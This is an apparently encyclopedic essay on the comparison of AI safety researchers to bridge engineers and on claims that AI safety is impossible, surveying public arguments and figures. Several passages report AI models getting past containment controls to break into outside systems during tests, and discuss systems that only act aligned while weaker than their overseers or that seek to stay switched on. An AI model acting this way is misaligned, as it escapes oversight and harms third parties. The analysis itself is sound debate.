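# The comparison of AI safety researchers to bridge engineers, and the argument that AI safety is impossible

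## What the bridge comparison claims

Critics who use the bridge comparison say that AI safety researchers resemble engineers who insist nobody can ever build a safe bridge. Clients would soon leave such an engineer, because people cross bridges every day and bridges seldom fall. The critics conclude that researchers who say the same about artificial intelligence deserve the same response. People on several sides of the debate over AI risk have used this comparison or a similar one, and not always to mock.

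AI safety is research on keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or because a system pursues goals nobody intended. A large part of it is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Some writers define alignment more broadly. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field that tries to make AI act in accordance with human values, which differs from following a user's intentions when the user intends something bad. Control is people's continuing ability to direct, correct or stop an AI system. A system can be aligned without being under control, since it might pursue exactly what its makers intended even though nobody could switch it off, and a badly aligned system might still have a working off switch.

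Much of the dispute is about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than people at almost every mental task, rather than the AI products now on sale. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at the AI company Anthropic, made this distinction in September 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10% but called the risk from present models low. He worried about superintelligence that arises from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

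### The argument in four steps

Set out as an argument, the comparison runs as follows.

1. AI safety researchers say that nobody can ever make advanced AI safe.
2. An engineer who said this of bridges would be wrong, because ordinary engineering practice makes bridges safe.
3. AI resembles bridges in the relevant respects.
4. So nobody needs to take the researchers seriously.

The critic is reasoning by analogy. If ordinary practice makes bridges safe, and AI is like a bridge in the ways that make the practice work, then ordinary practice can make AI safe too, and the researchers are wrong to say "never". To conclude that nobody needs to take the researchers seriously, the critic must also assume that people who are wrong about "never" have nothing else worth hearing. But a researcher could be wrong that nobody will ever make AI safe and still be right that nobody knows how to do it now.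 Much of the work that keeps bridges safe also involves studying how they can fail, so a critic who takes the comparison further may end up recommending more safety research.

The comparison is open to doubt. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* points out that a bridge designer knows exactly what a bridge has to do: stay up, and sway no more than a set amount under a given traffic load and wind. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do. If an AGI founded a company and ran it without supervision, nobody could write down in advance what it should do in every situation that matters.

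### Three uses of the comparison

The four steps spell out the dismissive use of the comparison, which holds that people who call safety impossible are simply poor engineers. Richard Hanania (2026) makes a similar argument about cars in *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?* He imagines testers who remove the seatbelts, airbags and automatic braking, watch many crash test dummies die, and decide that cars are inherently unsafe. He thinks most of the more alarming AI security incidents are much like that. His point is narrower than the bridge comparison, since he grants that there are reasons for concern and objects only to one way of reading the evidence. It also depends on how well the safeguards work. Car makers know from long experience how much a seatbelt helps, but people still dispute how well AI safeguards would hold against a much more capable system.

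Some critics use the comparison to ask, as an accusation, why these people are building the thing they call unsafe. Salon's *If AI kills us, don't blame the machine* (2026) uses the example of a cable car at the top of a steep San Francisco hill. No one would release the brakes without seeing where the tracks led, it argues, yet AI executives keep warning about products they are rushing to create. Salon suspects that the fear attracts investment. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026, addressed the question in his resignation post, which Hindustan Times quoted at length. He wrote that many people at OpenAI have not absorbed what is at stake, while those at Anthropic have, but believe that no one else will act responsibly and that they must therefore get there first.

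The accusation is about the companies' conduct. It leaves open whether anyone can make AI safe, because a reckless or hypocritical person can still give a correct warning. It also conflicts with the dismissive use of the comparison, since the builders can't be gambling with people's lives if their warnings are foolish. A critic can avoid this conflict by saying, as many do, that the builders don't believe their own warnings. AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* argues that this reading and its opposite, that the danger is real and imminent, have crowded out a third, that the warnings are sincere but mistaken. The third reading makes roughly the same claim as the dismissive use, without the mockery.

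People worried about AI reverse the comparison, arguing that nobody would cross a bridge whose own engineers gave it a one-in-ten chance of collapse. In the version in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Boeing's head of safety announces before takeoff that the next generation of planes has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that the company still does not know how to make it safe. Insiders do give estimates like this. Besides Hubinger's figure, Axios lists a 10% to 20% chance of extinction from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, and a 25% chance from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that things go "really, really badly".

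Insiders call such numbers p(doom). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that no scientific method produces them and that "doom" means extinction to some speakers and the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control to others. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* calls the forecasts guesswork that a percentage sign makes look mathematical. Other forecasters also give much lower figures. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) cites a group of 89 experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction, who put the chance of extinction through AI by the end of the century at 0.38%.

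These objections weaken the figure of one in ten more than they weaken the reversed use. A chance of 0.38% is about one in 260, which is still far above what bridge codes allow. And if the engineers of a new bridge reported that they could not estimate its chance of collapse, the authorities would not treat that as a reason to open it.

### What "safe" can mean

Some of the comparison's force comes from the word "safe", which has at least four senses in this debate. One is "free of all risk", and no bridge is safe in that sense.

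"Safe" may mean guaranteed to be safe, by a mathematical proof from stated assumptions about the system and the world. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, do not demand such a guarantee. On the book's website, they answer no to the question *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* and add that a proof that a superintelligence will be good is probably impossible even in principle. Their reason, which also applies to bridges, is that a proof holds in the real world only so far as its assumptions are true, and they may be wrong.

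Working engineers mostly use "safe" to mean acceptable risk, a probability of failure low enough that a society lets people build and use the thing. In *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, an engineer with experience in oil and gas describes the process. Engineers list what could go wrong with a plant, such as an ageing tower collapsing on bystanders (one chance in 100) or a gas leak poisoning an operator (one in 10,000). They plot each event by likelihood and severity, then work on the worst ones until they reach an acceptable level. The engineer calls choosing that level the trillion-dollar question and says the answer varies by industry.

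AI has no agreed safety standard. *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* argues that without one, it is meaningless to verify that a model is safe or to call it "partly safe". One commenter objected that standards for AI are both impossible and unnecessary. The lack of a standard does not make a machine more dangerous, but it does leave people who call the machine safe without a definite claim to defend.

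Finally, a thing may be safe for some people and not for others. A driver chooses to cross a bridge, but the people living under it did not choose the risk that it will fall on them. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, told The Irish Times that the people who bear most of the risk from AI are not the ones making the decisions, and she compared AI executives to bankers before the 2008 financial crisis. A risk that looks small to the people taking it may be unacceptable to those who had no say.

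The argument weakens if "safe" keeps the same meaning through all four steps. If "safe" means free of risk or guaranteed, the imaginary bridge engineer is right and step 2 is false. If it means acceptable risk, the engineer is wrong, but the critic must show that AI safety researchers deny that AI could ever reach an acceptable risk. Some do, but others, like Yudkowsky and Soares in the passage on proof, deny only that anyone can have a guarantee. A critic who quotes them on guarantees and then cites the everyday safety of bridges to refute them has switched from the first meaning to the second.

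### What "impossible" can mean

In its strongest sense, "impossible" means contradictory, like a square circle. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and an opinion piece published by the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc calls a "safe frontier model" an oxymoron. It argues that developers build these models to be so flexible that no one understands what they should and should not do. That is a serious complaint about the design, but it does not make the phrase self-contradictory, since someone might yet find a way to restrict or specify the behaviour. A definition can create a real contradiction. Cal Newport, in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, describes superintelligence as AI so much smarter than humans that we cannot hope to contain or control it. On that definition, "controlled superintelligence" is a contradiction, but this leaves open whether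 people could control a system that was merely far more capable than they are.

A second sense comes from the theory of computation. A yes-or-no question is undecidable when no single algorithm answers it correctly for every input. *The verification gap* cites undecidability results to argue that no universal algorithm can guarantee that an AI system will behave safely in future.

Others mean that safety is bound to fail in the long run. Suppose the chance of failure in any year, given that none has happened yet, never falls below some fixed number *h*. The chance of getting through *t* years is then at most (1 − *h*)^*t*, which approaches zero as *t* grows. So a bridge with a one-in-a-million chance of collapse every year, for ever, is almost certain to collapse eventually. Over a century, though, its chance of collapse is only about one in 10,000, a risk people would accept. Whether "bound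 to fail" is alarming depends on how large *h* is, whether people can reduce it as they learn, and whether anyone can rebuild afterwards.

In its weakest sense, "impossible" means out of reach of present methods. In *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, also on their website, Yudkowsky and Soares say they do not think it technically possible for a team using "anything like modern methods" to build a superintelligence without causing a catastrophe. Hubinger makes a still weaker claim, that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people could lose control of superintelligence, but Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes him as believing strongly that a good outcome is possible, probably on some path other than the industry's default one. Claims like these may stop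 being true if someone invents a better method, but they can still be enough to justify alarm. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* makes the comparatively optimistic assumption in its title and still concludes that humanity is not up to the task unless governments and developers take the risk of extinction more seriously.

### No method for every case

Arguments from undecidability make it easy to confuse the order of "every" and "some". Suppose there is an endless series of bridge inspection manuals, where Manual 1 covers bridges with one span, Manual 2 covers bridges with up to two, Manual 3 up to three, and so on. Every bridge has a manual that covers it, but no single manual covers every bridge, because some bridge always has more spans than the manual allows. Combining a finite number of manuals doesn't solve this, because the combined manual still has a maximum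 number of spans.

Write *S*(*m*, *c*) for "method *m* settles whether case *c* is safe". Three claims then look alike and differ a great deal.

| Claim | In symbols | For the bridges and manuals |
|---|---|---|
| No method settles every case | ∀*m* ∃*c* ¬*S*(*m*, *c*) | True |
| There is some case that no method settles | ∃*c* ∀*m* ¬*S*(*m*, *c*) | False |
| Nobody can make any case safe | ∀*c* (nobody can make *c* safe) | False, if even one bridge is sound |

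The symbol ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is", and ¬ means "not". The first two rows contain the same parts in a different order. If there is a case that no method settles, then no method settles every case, but the reverse does not follow. The last row differs more, because it is about what people can build, while the other two are about what they can find out by checking, and a bridge may be sound even if no inspector knows how to assess it.

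*The verification gap* relies on the undecidability result that every checking procedure fails on some AI system. This result belongs in the first row, with AI systems in place of bridges. But developers do not have to check every possible system. They choose what to build, and they could in principle build only systems that some available method can check. The undecidability result does not settle whether any of those systems would be as capable as the ones developers want to build.

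## How the comparison has been used in public

The earliest use of the bridge wording against AI safety researchers has not been traced. Similar comparisons that use a car, an aeroplane or a nuclear plant instead of a bridge date back to at least 2016, and most people who used them gave an argument along with the joke.

### LeCun's car without brakes

Early in 2016, Yann LeCun, one of the inventors of deep learning, wrote a Facebook post about people who feared an AI apocalypse. He thought one was extremely unlikely and, if possible at all, decades away. He wrote that engineers would have to make many stupid mistakes and have no concern for safety to build robots that took over the world, like building a car with no seatbelts, no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody could turn off. Luke Muehlhauser's *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (2016) quoted the post at length and answered it.

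LeCun's car comparison resembles the dismissive use of the bridge comparison. He used mock tags to mark the post as not really serious, but it contains an argument about probability. If a disaster requires five blunders, each with a one-in-ten chance, all five will happen together only once in 100,000 tries. That figure assumes the blunders are independent. A company racing a competitor may leave out the brakes, the seatbelts and the off switch for the same reason, and then the chance of all the blunders together is much closer to the chance of one.

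LeCun also suggested that if somebody did build a malevolent AGI, others could build a narrow AI whose only skill was destroying it. He reasoned that, with equal computing power, the narrow AI would win because it could devote all its computing power to the fight, while the AGI would need some of its own to take over the world. Muehlhauser took this part to be the joke and did not address it. The suggestion also assumes that a system with one narrow skill could beat an opponent that can change its methods.

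Muehlhauser, a former executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied to the rest by agreeing that any danger was probably decades off and pointing out that he and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had been saying so all along. The computer scientist Andrew Ng made a similar point about timing when he compared fear of extinction through AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars. Mint's *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack* revived the remark in 2026. Ng was mostly mocking the fear, but he was also making a small argument that the problem is too distant to deserve attention. That argument gets weaker as the technology improves, and it gives no reason to think the problem is easy.

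Muehlhauser also objected that nobody he knew was worried about malevolent machines; the worry was about convergent instrumental goals. These are aims, such as staying switched on or acquiring resources, that help with almost any task but can lead a system to hurt people. He quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell on a closely related problem. If a system optimises over *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the other variables to extreme values, and people may care a great deal about one of those variables.

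If a self-driving car's only objective is to minimise the time taken over a 30-kilometre journey, it will drive as fast as it can, because at *v* kilometres an hour the journey takes 30/*v* hours. Going from 140 to 150 kilometres an hour saves less than a minute and makes a crash much more likely, but the car will still speed up because its objective does not include danger.

This is a better reply to LeCun than the point about malevolence alone, because it doesn't depend on designers making stupid mistakes. Designers can include every safety part they think of and still build a dangerous machine if its objective omits something they care about. LeCun could answer that competent engineers look for such omissions and correct them, as car makers do. He and Muehlhauser would then disagree about whether engineers would find the omission in time, and the comparison with cars can't settle that.

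### Aeroplanes and past false alarms

The economics blogger Nicholas Decker, who expects alignment to happen by default, used aeroplanes to argue for correcting faults as they appear. He was objecting to *AI 2040*, which proposes pausing AI development at a high level of capability and using the AI to research alignment before going further. In a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker In Hell*, he says there is no grand theory of why aeroplanes crash. Engineers find metal fatigue in an engine, mandate inspections, and move on to the next problem. They also test in advance, build in redundancy and monitor for anything unusual, so they don't always need a crash to learn from. If someone invented flying saucers, he adds, engineers would make them safe by the same methods, and nobody needs to work on that beforehand.

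Decker makes a related comparison that is also dismissive, but with very little mockery. He dismisses research carried out apart from the systems it is meant to make safe. Decker thinks engineers can make a thing safe without a deep theory of it, so long as they can keep testing and repairing it. This differs from the view that bridges are safe because engineers understand them.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, responded by asking whether Decker's method of correcting each fault as it is noticed would work on Decker himself. He imagines Decker enslaved in Hell by demons who are duller than he is and extremely slow. They beat him for each mistake and harder for each attempt to escape, and eventually he makes no mistakes and no longer tries to escape. The demons then plan to make a million copies of him and of each of his friends, and to give them all great strength. They have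 corrected every fault they noticed, but they have only taught him how to behave while they are stronger. Bridge engineers don't face this problem, because metal fatigue doesn't depend on whether anyone is inspecting the bridge.

Decker arrived in Hell with his own wishes, and the beatings changed his conduct but not those wishes. The story assumes that an AI system would be like him in this respect. Someone on Decker's side could say that developers train an AI system from the start, so the training forms whatever wishes it has. The real disagreement is about whether training gives a system the right goals or only teaches it to act as if it had them. Comparing AI systems to aeroplanes doesn't help settle this, because aeroplanes have no goals.

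Other critics appeal to the history of technology as a whole. The investor Marc Andreessen's 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* treats fear of AI as the latest in a long line of panics over inventions such as electric lighting, cars and radio. He acknowledged that many technologies have also done harm. His argument, that people who raise alarms about new technology have a poor record, is similar to the dismissive use of the bridge comparison.

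The usual reply is that this record suffers from survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by its survivors. A list of false alarms includes only technologies that turned out safe, and someone else could list warnings that people wrongly ignored. The bias is worse for extinction, because only a species that has survived can look back at its history. People would find no human extinction in their past whether earlier inventions had carried a 1% or a 50% chance of causing one, so its absence is very little evidence about the risk. A long history with few near misses or smaller disasters would still be some evidence of safety. The reply weakens Andreessen's evidence but doesn't show that AI is dangerous.

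Hanania's reading of the same history partly avoids this objection because he counts the deaths. He writes that cars, aeroplanes, railways and guns all killed people as soon as anyone used them, and that new technologies usually reveal their risks quickly. If AI follows that pattern, small accidents will come before large ones and developers will have time to learn from them. But the pattern comes from machines that could not hide a fault or copy themselves, and it can't be used to predict how much time there would be between a small accident and a large one.

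### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

The argument reached a much larger audience on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) quotes his posts at length. Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI, another former employer, of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many senior people tone this down for the press while admitting their fear in private. He asked researchers at the labs whether they wanted to start training a superintelligence without a rigorous understanding of its mind.

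Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* describes Coxon as having worked on AI safety at both companies. In his own post, Coxon says he did research on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from a very large body of data. Pretraining makes models more capable, so in the comparison he was one of the people building the bridge.

Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and gave his estimate of more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI systems as they grow more capable), also confirmed Coxon's account, writing in a personal capacity. Marks said that more senior employees tend to be more worried. He said developers continue partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe they are racing against less responsible rivals. He does safety research because he hopes it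 will make the worst outcomes less likely, which suggests he does not think safety is impossible.

Other people had left AI companies over similar fears. Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate* mentions William Saunders, who told a US Senate committee in 2024 that he had lost faith in OpenAI's ability to make responsible decisions on its own, and Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026. Coxon's post spread much further. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported over 115 million views, and a week after the resignation Understanding AI reported over 170 million. These figures count how often X displayed the post, so presumably fewer people read it. CNN, CBS and Fox News interviewed Coxon, and the gossip site TMZ asked the actor Matt Damon about human extinction.

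Understanding AI suggests that the public was ready to listen after a summer of reports about companies struggling to control their AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Senator Bernie Sanders soon said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, according to Fortune (2026).

### Planes, power stations and products

In the days that followed, the aeroplane comparison was used again, this time to support worries about AI. Axios imagined a warning from a Boeing safety chief, which resembles the reversed use of the bridge comparison. The argument is that people should hold AI to the standard they apply to planes, drugs and nuclear reactors. Axios also cautioned that, inside a lab, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for great uncertainty about a technology without precedent. The same estimate from Boeing's engineers would be more definite,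 because they have decades of flights to base it on. Even if passengers took it as an admission of ignorance, they would still have good reason to get off.

David Robinson, who left OpenAI after three and a half years, made a similar comparison in an essay for The Atlantic. He called on AI companies to work like the aviation and nuclear industries, with layers of redundant safeguards, so that one person's mistake cannot lead to disaster. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 product launches and led the drafting of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports his complaints that OpenAI fixed problems only after they appeared, and that the labs work with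 far less redundancy than a nuclear plant although a permanent loss of control would do more harm than any meltdown.

Robinson also uses a related comparison in reverse, and he argues for it from experience. He and Decker admire different habits in aviation, both of which airlines practice. Decker likes the way engineers patch faults as they find them, and Robinson likes the planning and redundancy that stop a single fault from killing anyone. Robinson's demand makes sense only if better engineering would make AI safer, so he can't be one of the researchers in the joke who say nothing ever will.

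Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, treated AI as a product like any other. In remarks reported by Business Today, his advice to a company that is not confident a product is safe was "don't release it". He said a company that feels its AI development is becoming uncontrollable should pause, fix the problem and carry on. He thought market forces already gave companies enough reason to do this and saw no need for new laws.

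Huang's advice resembles the dismissive use of the comparison, but it is milder because he offers an argument and ridicules no one. He assumes that ordinary commercial caution works for AI. "Don't release it" is sound advice about a product that can hurt people only after it goes on sale, but the incident that alarmed people most that summer happened during a test. Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that in July, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Huang's advice to pause does apply to such cases, and he told another interviewer that unsafe labs should shut down. His case against new laws is weaker, because a company that pauses bears the whole cost of the delay, while much of the harm from an accident may fall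 on outsiders.

Hanania published his comparison with crash tests without seatbelts on the day Coxon resigned, and the same incidents are relevant to it. Anthropic's first account of its accidents supports him. In July the company disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real systems on three occasions, during tests that staff had mistakenly left connected to the internet, and it called these failures of operations more than of alignment. After finding a fourth case in September, Anthropic put more weight on alignment. It said that the faulty set-ups had made the break-ins possible, but that the models had gone ahead because of biased reasoning and recklessness. In the OpenAI incident at Hugging Face, safeguards were at least partly in place, and the models got past them. Hanania's comparison therefore explains some of what went wrong at Anthropic and much less of what went wrong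 at OpenAI.

Some security specialists took a middle position. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits told Hall that the incidents so far had generally been security incidents, and that better security practice might be a more attainable place to start, though he admitted that alignment looked much harder than his own work. Nidhi Aggarwal of the security company HackerOne was less reassured. Defenders developed their methods against human attackers, who need sleep, and she thought that 10,000 agents working together would eventually find a way in. Like those who use the comparison dismissively, Dinaburg assumes that an existing engineering discipline applies to the problem, but he isn't dismissive and he specifies which part of the problem he means.

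### The accusation from both sides

Critics also renewed the charge that the builders were acting against their own warnings. Mint called Anthropic's position unfalsifiable and circular, because the company was founded to be more careful than OpenAI and yet pursues a technology that it says could kill a great many people. This criticism is similar to the accusing use, and Mint backed it by asking why everyone should be safer if the first runaway improvement in AI happens at Anthropic. The company had partly answered this in June, arguing that slowing down could let the least cautious developers catch up. But Mint's question still stands, because being first helps only if Anthropic can control what it builds, and Hubinger had just said that the company had no plan for controlling superintelligence.

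People on the safety side made the accusation as well. On 18 November 2026, just before Anthropic's planned sale of shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, joined scientists, legal scholars and technology leaders in signing a statement against Anthropic's reputation for safety. According to the Center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the signatories object that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI escaping human control "yet races to build it first". Because the signatories accept the warning but condemn the race, a critic who treats safety researchers and AI companies as one group with one interest would have trouble explaining the statement.

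### The charge of marketing

Many sceptics thought the warnings were advertising. Hindustan Times expressed this suspicion in a mock sales pitch, in which a company says its product could destroy the world and invites the customer to imagine what it could do for office performance targets. The mockery rests on a claim about motives that people can check.

There is some evidence that AI companies use warnings as marketing. Axios noted that Hubinger's post came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and that many people took the post for either a terrible blunder or deliberate fear marketing. Salon points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned energy companies about an AI attack on the electricity grid while trying to sell them OpenAI's products. This is much stronger evidence than the timing of Hubinger's post, because the same customers received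 the warning and the sales pitch together.

Coxon had anticipated the charge and wrote that his post was no "marketing stunt". He told Axios that he had left two months before he would have received his equity in the company, so he had nothing to gain from a higher share price. This is good evidence about Coxon's motives but weaker evidence about those of his former employers, who might profit from a warning he gave in good faith.

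In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the blogger thezvi argues that the companies are unlikely to be trying to advertise the danger. According to the post, they discourage their staff from talking about extinction, mostly through social pressure and sometimes by withholding permission, and the most worried employees keep resigning so that they can speak. However, Hubinger and Marks spoke while employed, so any pressure did not stop everyone.

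The longest reply came from Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He distinguishes three stories that cynics tell. In one, the companies exaggerate the danger to make their products look powerful. In another, they want to distract from harms AI already causes, such as plagiarism and water use. The third, which he thinks is the most popular, is regulatory capture, in which large firms keep smaller rivals out by encouraging rules that only large firms can meet.

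Alexander's reply to all three is that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics. Over half gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing extinction or something similarly bad, and 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority. Geoffrey Hinton gave up a job at Google to warn people, and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, gives similar warnings and doesn't belong to a major AI company. Alexander mentions that LeCun, who isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion, and if financial interest discredits warnings, it ought to discredit reassurance too.

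Alexander's other main evidence is that Dario Amodei voiced his fears about AI before he founded Anthropic, which makes it very hard to believe that he invented them to promote the company. In October 2013, Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others in a conversation with a 62-page transcript. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and he had no job in the technology industry. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he worried on a podcast about an arms race between AI developers, and he hired an adviser who proposed a coalition of labs to prevent one.

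Alexander concludes that all three stories are "clearly false", which goes further than his evidence. He shows that Amodei did not make up the danger to sell Claude, but people can sincerely hold a belief that is also useful to them. Altman may have believed what he told the energy companies. Regulatory capture doesn't require insincerity either, because a rule can shut out small firms whatever its supporters intended.

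Two of the industry's critics made that complaint without deciding whether the fear was real. Hindustan Times quotes Aidan Gomez, who founded the smaller AI company Cohere, asking why a handful of dominant firms should write the safety rules for the whole world. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that labs that want to slow down can simply do so, and that requests for government help are requests for protection from competitors. Amodei answers that the labs need at least a waiver from competition law, because regulators might otherwise treat an agreement to slow down as illegal collusion. People can settle this dispute about how to write the rules without knowing what anyone privately believes.

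Hindustan Times itself argues that the warnings have grown louder because the danger has grown. It cites the attack on Hugging Face and similar attacks by systems from several labs. Even Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government created to help guard against such threats, accidentally launched an attack while testing a model. But the companies' valuations rose over the same months, so the timing also fits a commercial explanation. The incidents are better evidence than the timing because they happened regardless of what the companies hoped to gain by talking about them.

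Philip Ball made a subtler complaint, which doesn't depend on anyone lying, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Prospect, 7 October 2026). In his view, the technology industry has spent years promoting the idea of brilliant men whose creations are beyond ordinary understanding, and now seems to believe it. Journalists then assume that the people who make AI must know best what it will do to the world. He cites the linguist Emily Bender, who was dismayed by how journalists decided who counted as an expert. His essay is related to the accusing use, but it challenges the industry's authority more than its honesty, and he gives reasons for the challenge.

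Alexander's evidence that the builders are sincere does not answer Ball, who already grants that they may be. A stronger objection comes from the history in Ball's own essay. He recalls that Bostrom, a philosopher, published *Superintelligence* in 2014 and that the physicist Stephen Hawking often gave similar warnings. Neither worked in the AI industry, so the industry may have amplified the story, but it did not start it. Ball also says that the real counter-argument to the industry's claims concerns their framing, not the numbers. He may be right that the people who build a bridge should not be the only ones to judge it, but someone else would then have to inspect it, and one cannot tell from his argument about framing what they would find.

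## Who says safety is impossible, and who says less

The bridge comparison begins with the claim that AI safety researchers think nobody can ever make advanced AI safe. A few people do think so. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argued in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the problem of controlling a superintelligence has no solution. Remmelt Ellen, in *The Control Problem* (2023), reached a similar view through the work of Forrest Landry, a systems theorist and philosopher of design. Other well-known pessimists make a weaker claim, and some people, such as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, think ordinary methods will be enough.

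| Position | Who holds it | What they recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can make superintelligence safe, even in principle | Yampolskiy, Landry, Ellen | Not building it |
| People could make it safe, but not with present methods or in the time available | The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | An international halt |
| Ordinary engineering and resilient institutions can keep AI safe | LeCun, Narayanan, Kapoor | Normal regulation of each use as it arises |
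| Developers are already making AI safe, step by step | Hanania | Carrying on |

### Impossible in principle

Yampolskiy complains that safety research assumes its central problem can be solved, although nobody has shown that it can. He says computer scientists normally check whether a problem is unsolvable before they invest in it. He argues that the control problem is unsolvable, and that people can at best hope for "Safer AI", never AI that is 100% safe.

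Yampolskiy's impossibility claim is narrower than it seems. He accepts that people can fully verify and control a program that plays noughts and crosses. He concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because anyone who could control that could also control easier systems. But failing to control the hardest case doesn't show whether the easier ones can be controlled. He adds that the hardest case matters to everyone because advancing technology will eventually force people to face it. People could prove that prediction wrong by not building such a superintelligence, which is what he wants them to do.

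No bridge is 100% safe either, so Yampolskiy needs another premise to conclude that AI is not safe enough. His premise is that there is no such thing as partial safety where extinction is possible. Taken literally, this means a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction is no better than certain extinction. The premise is more plausible if the risk recurs every year and never shrinks, but then the size of the yearly risk matters, as it does for a bridge.

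Yampolskiy quotes at length the best reply to his own view, which comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky wrote that calling friendly AI theoretically impossible is a claim about every possible design for a mind, so a single counterexample would refute it. He compared it to saying that nobody could ever build a heavier-than-air flying machine, and added that some human minds are already nice and wish they were nicer. Humans are a poor counterexample for a superintelligence, since nobody knows whether a person's kindness would survive a vast increase in power, but Yudkowsky is right that the claim has to cover every possible design. Yampolskiy agrees with him that people should study the problem closely before declaring it impossible, and believes he has done so.

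Yudkowsky also noticed that people use "impossible" both for a mathematical proof from stated axioms and for "I can't see any way to do that". He said he had always meant the second. Yampolskiy says he is aiming for the first, with proofs "where possible", so part of his case is informal argument. An informal argument can give good reason to expect failure, but it can't rule out every design as a proof would.

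Ellen is more tentative in the title of his post, where he asks whether the control problem is "unsolved or unsolvable". He argues that machines able to maintain themselves would in the long run change the world to suit their own physical needs, whatever goals people first gave them. A commenter on *The Control Problem* objected that this showed at best that the problem was unsolvable in practice, not in logic. Ellen replied that practical unsolvability would also justify doing everything possible to restrict corporate AI development. That is a reasonable answer about policy, and it means his recommendation doesn't depend on the problem being logically unsolvable.

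Ellen is also the programme coordinator of AI Safety Camp, which helps newcomers start research in the field, so defenders of the researchers can't say that everyone who calls safety impossible is an outsider.

Some philosophers claim that the impossibility is a matter of logic. *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem* sets aside the empirical question of how to control an AI and takes the problem to be how humans could control one "arbitrarily". That is a demanding standard, since even a driver can't make a car do arbitrary things. People might be able to stop a superintelligence from killing anyone even if they couldn't make it do whatever they liked.

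### Possible, but not in time

In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky denies that AI safety is impossible, which is the claim the bridge comparison attributes to people like him. MIRI, which publishes the essay, is the natural target of the comparison because it has a reputation as the gloomiest organisation in the field. Yudkowsky writes that "none of this is about anything being impossible in principle", and says he is not asking for provable alignment or for certainty that an AI won't kill everyone.

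He would accept a powerful AGI that carried out some crucial task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. No authority would open a bridge with a risk like that. He argues that with current techniques, the chance of everyone dying is close to 1. He thinks nearly all the difficulty lies in getting below that, and that anyone who managed it could probably reduce the chance to under 5% with only slightly more effort.

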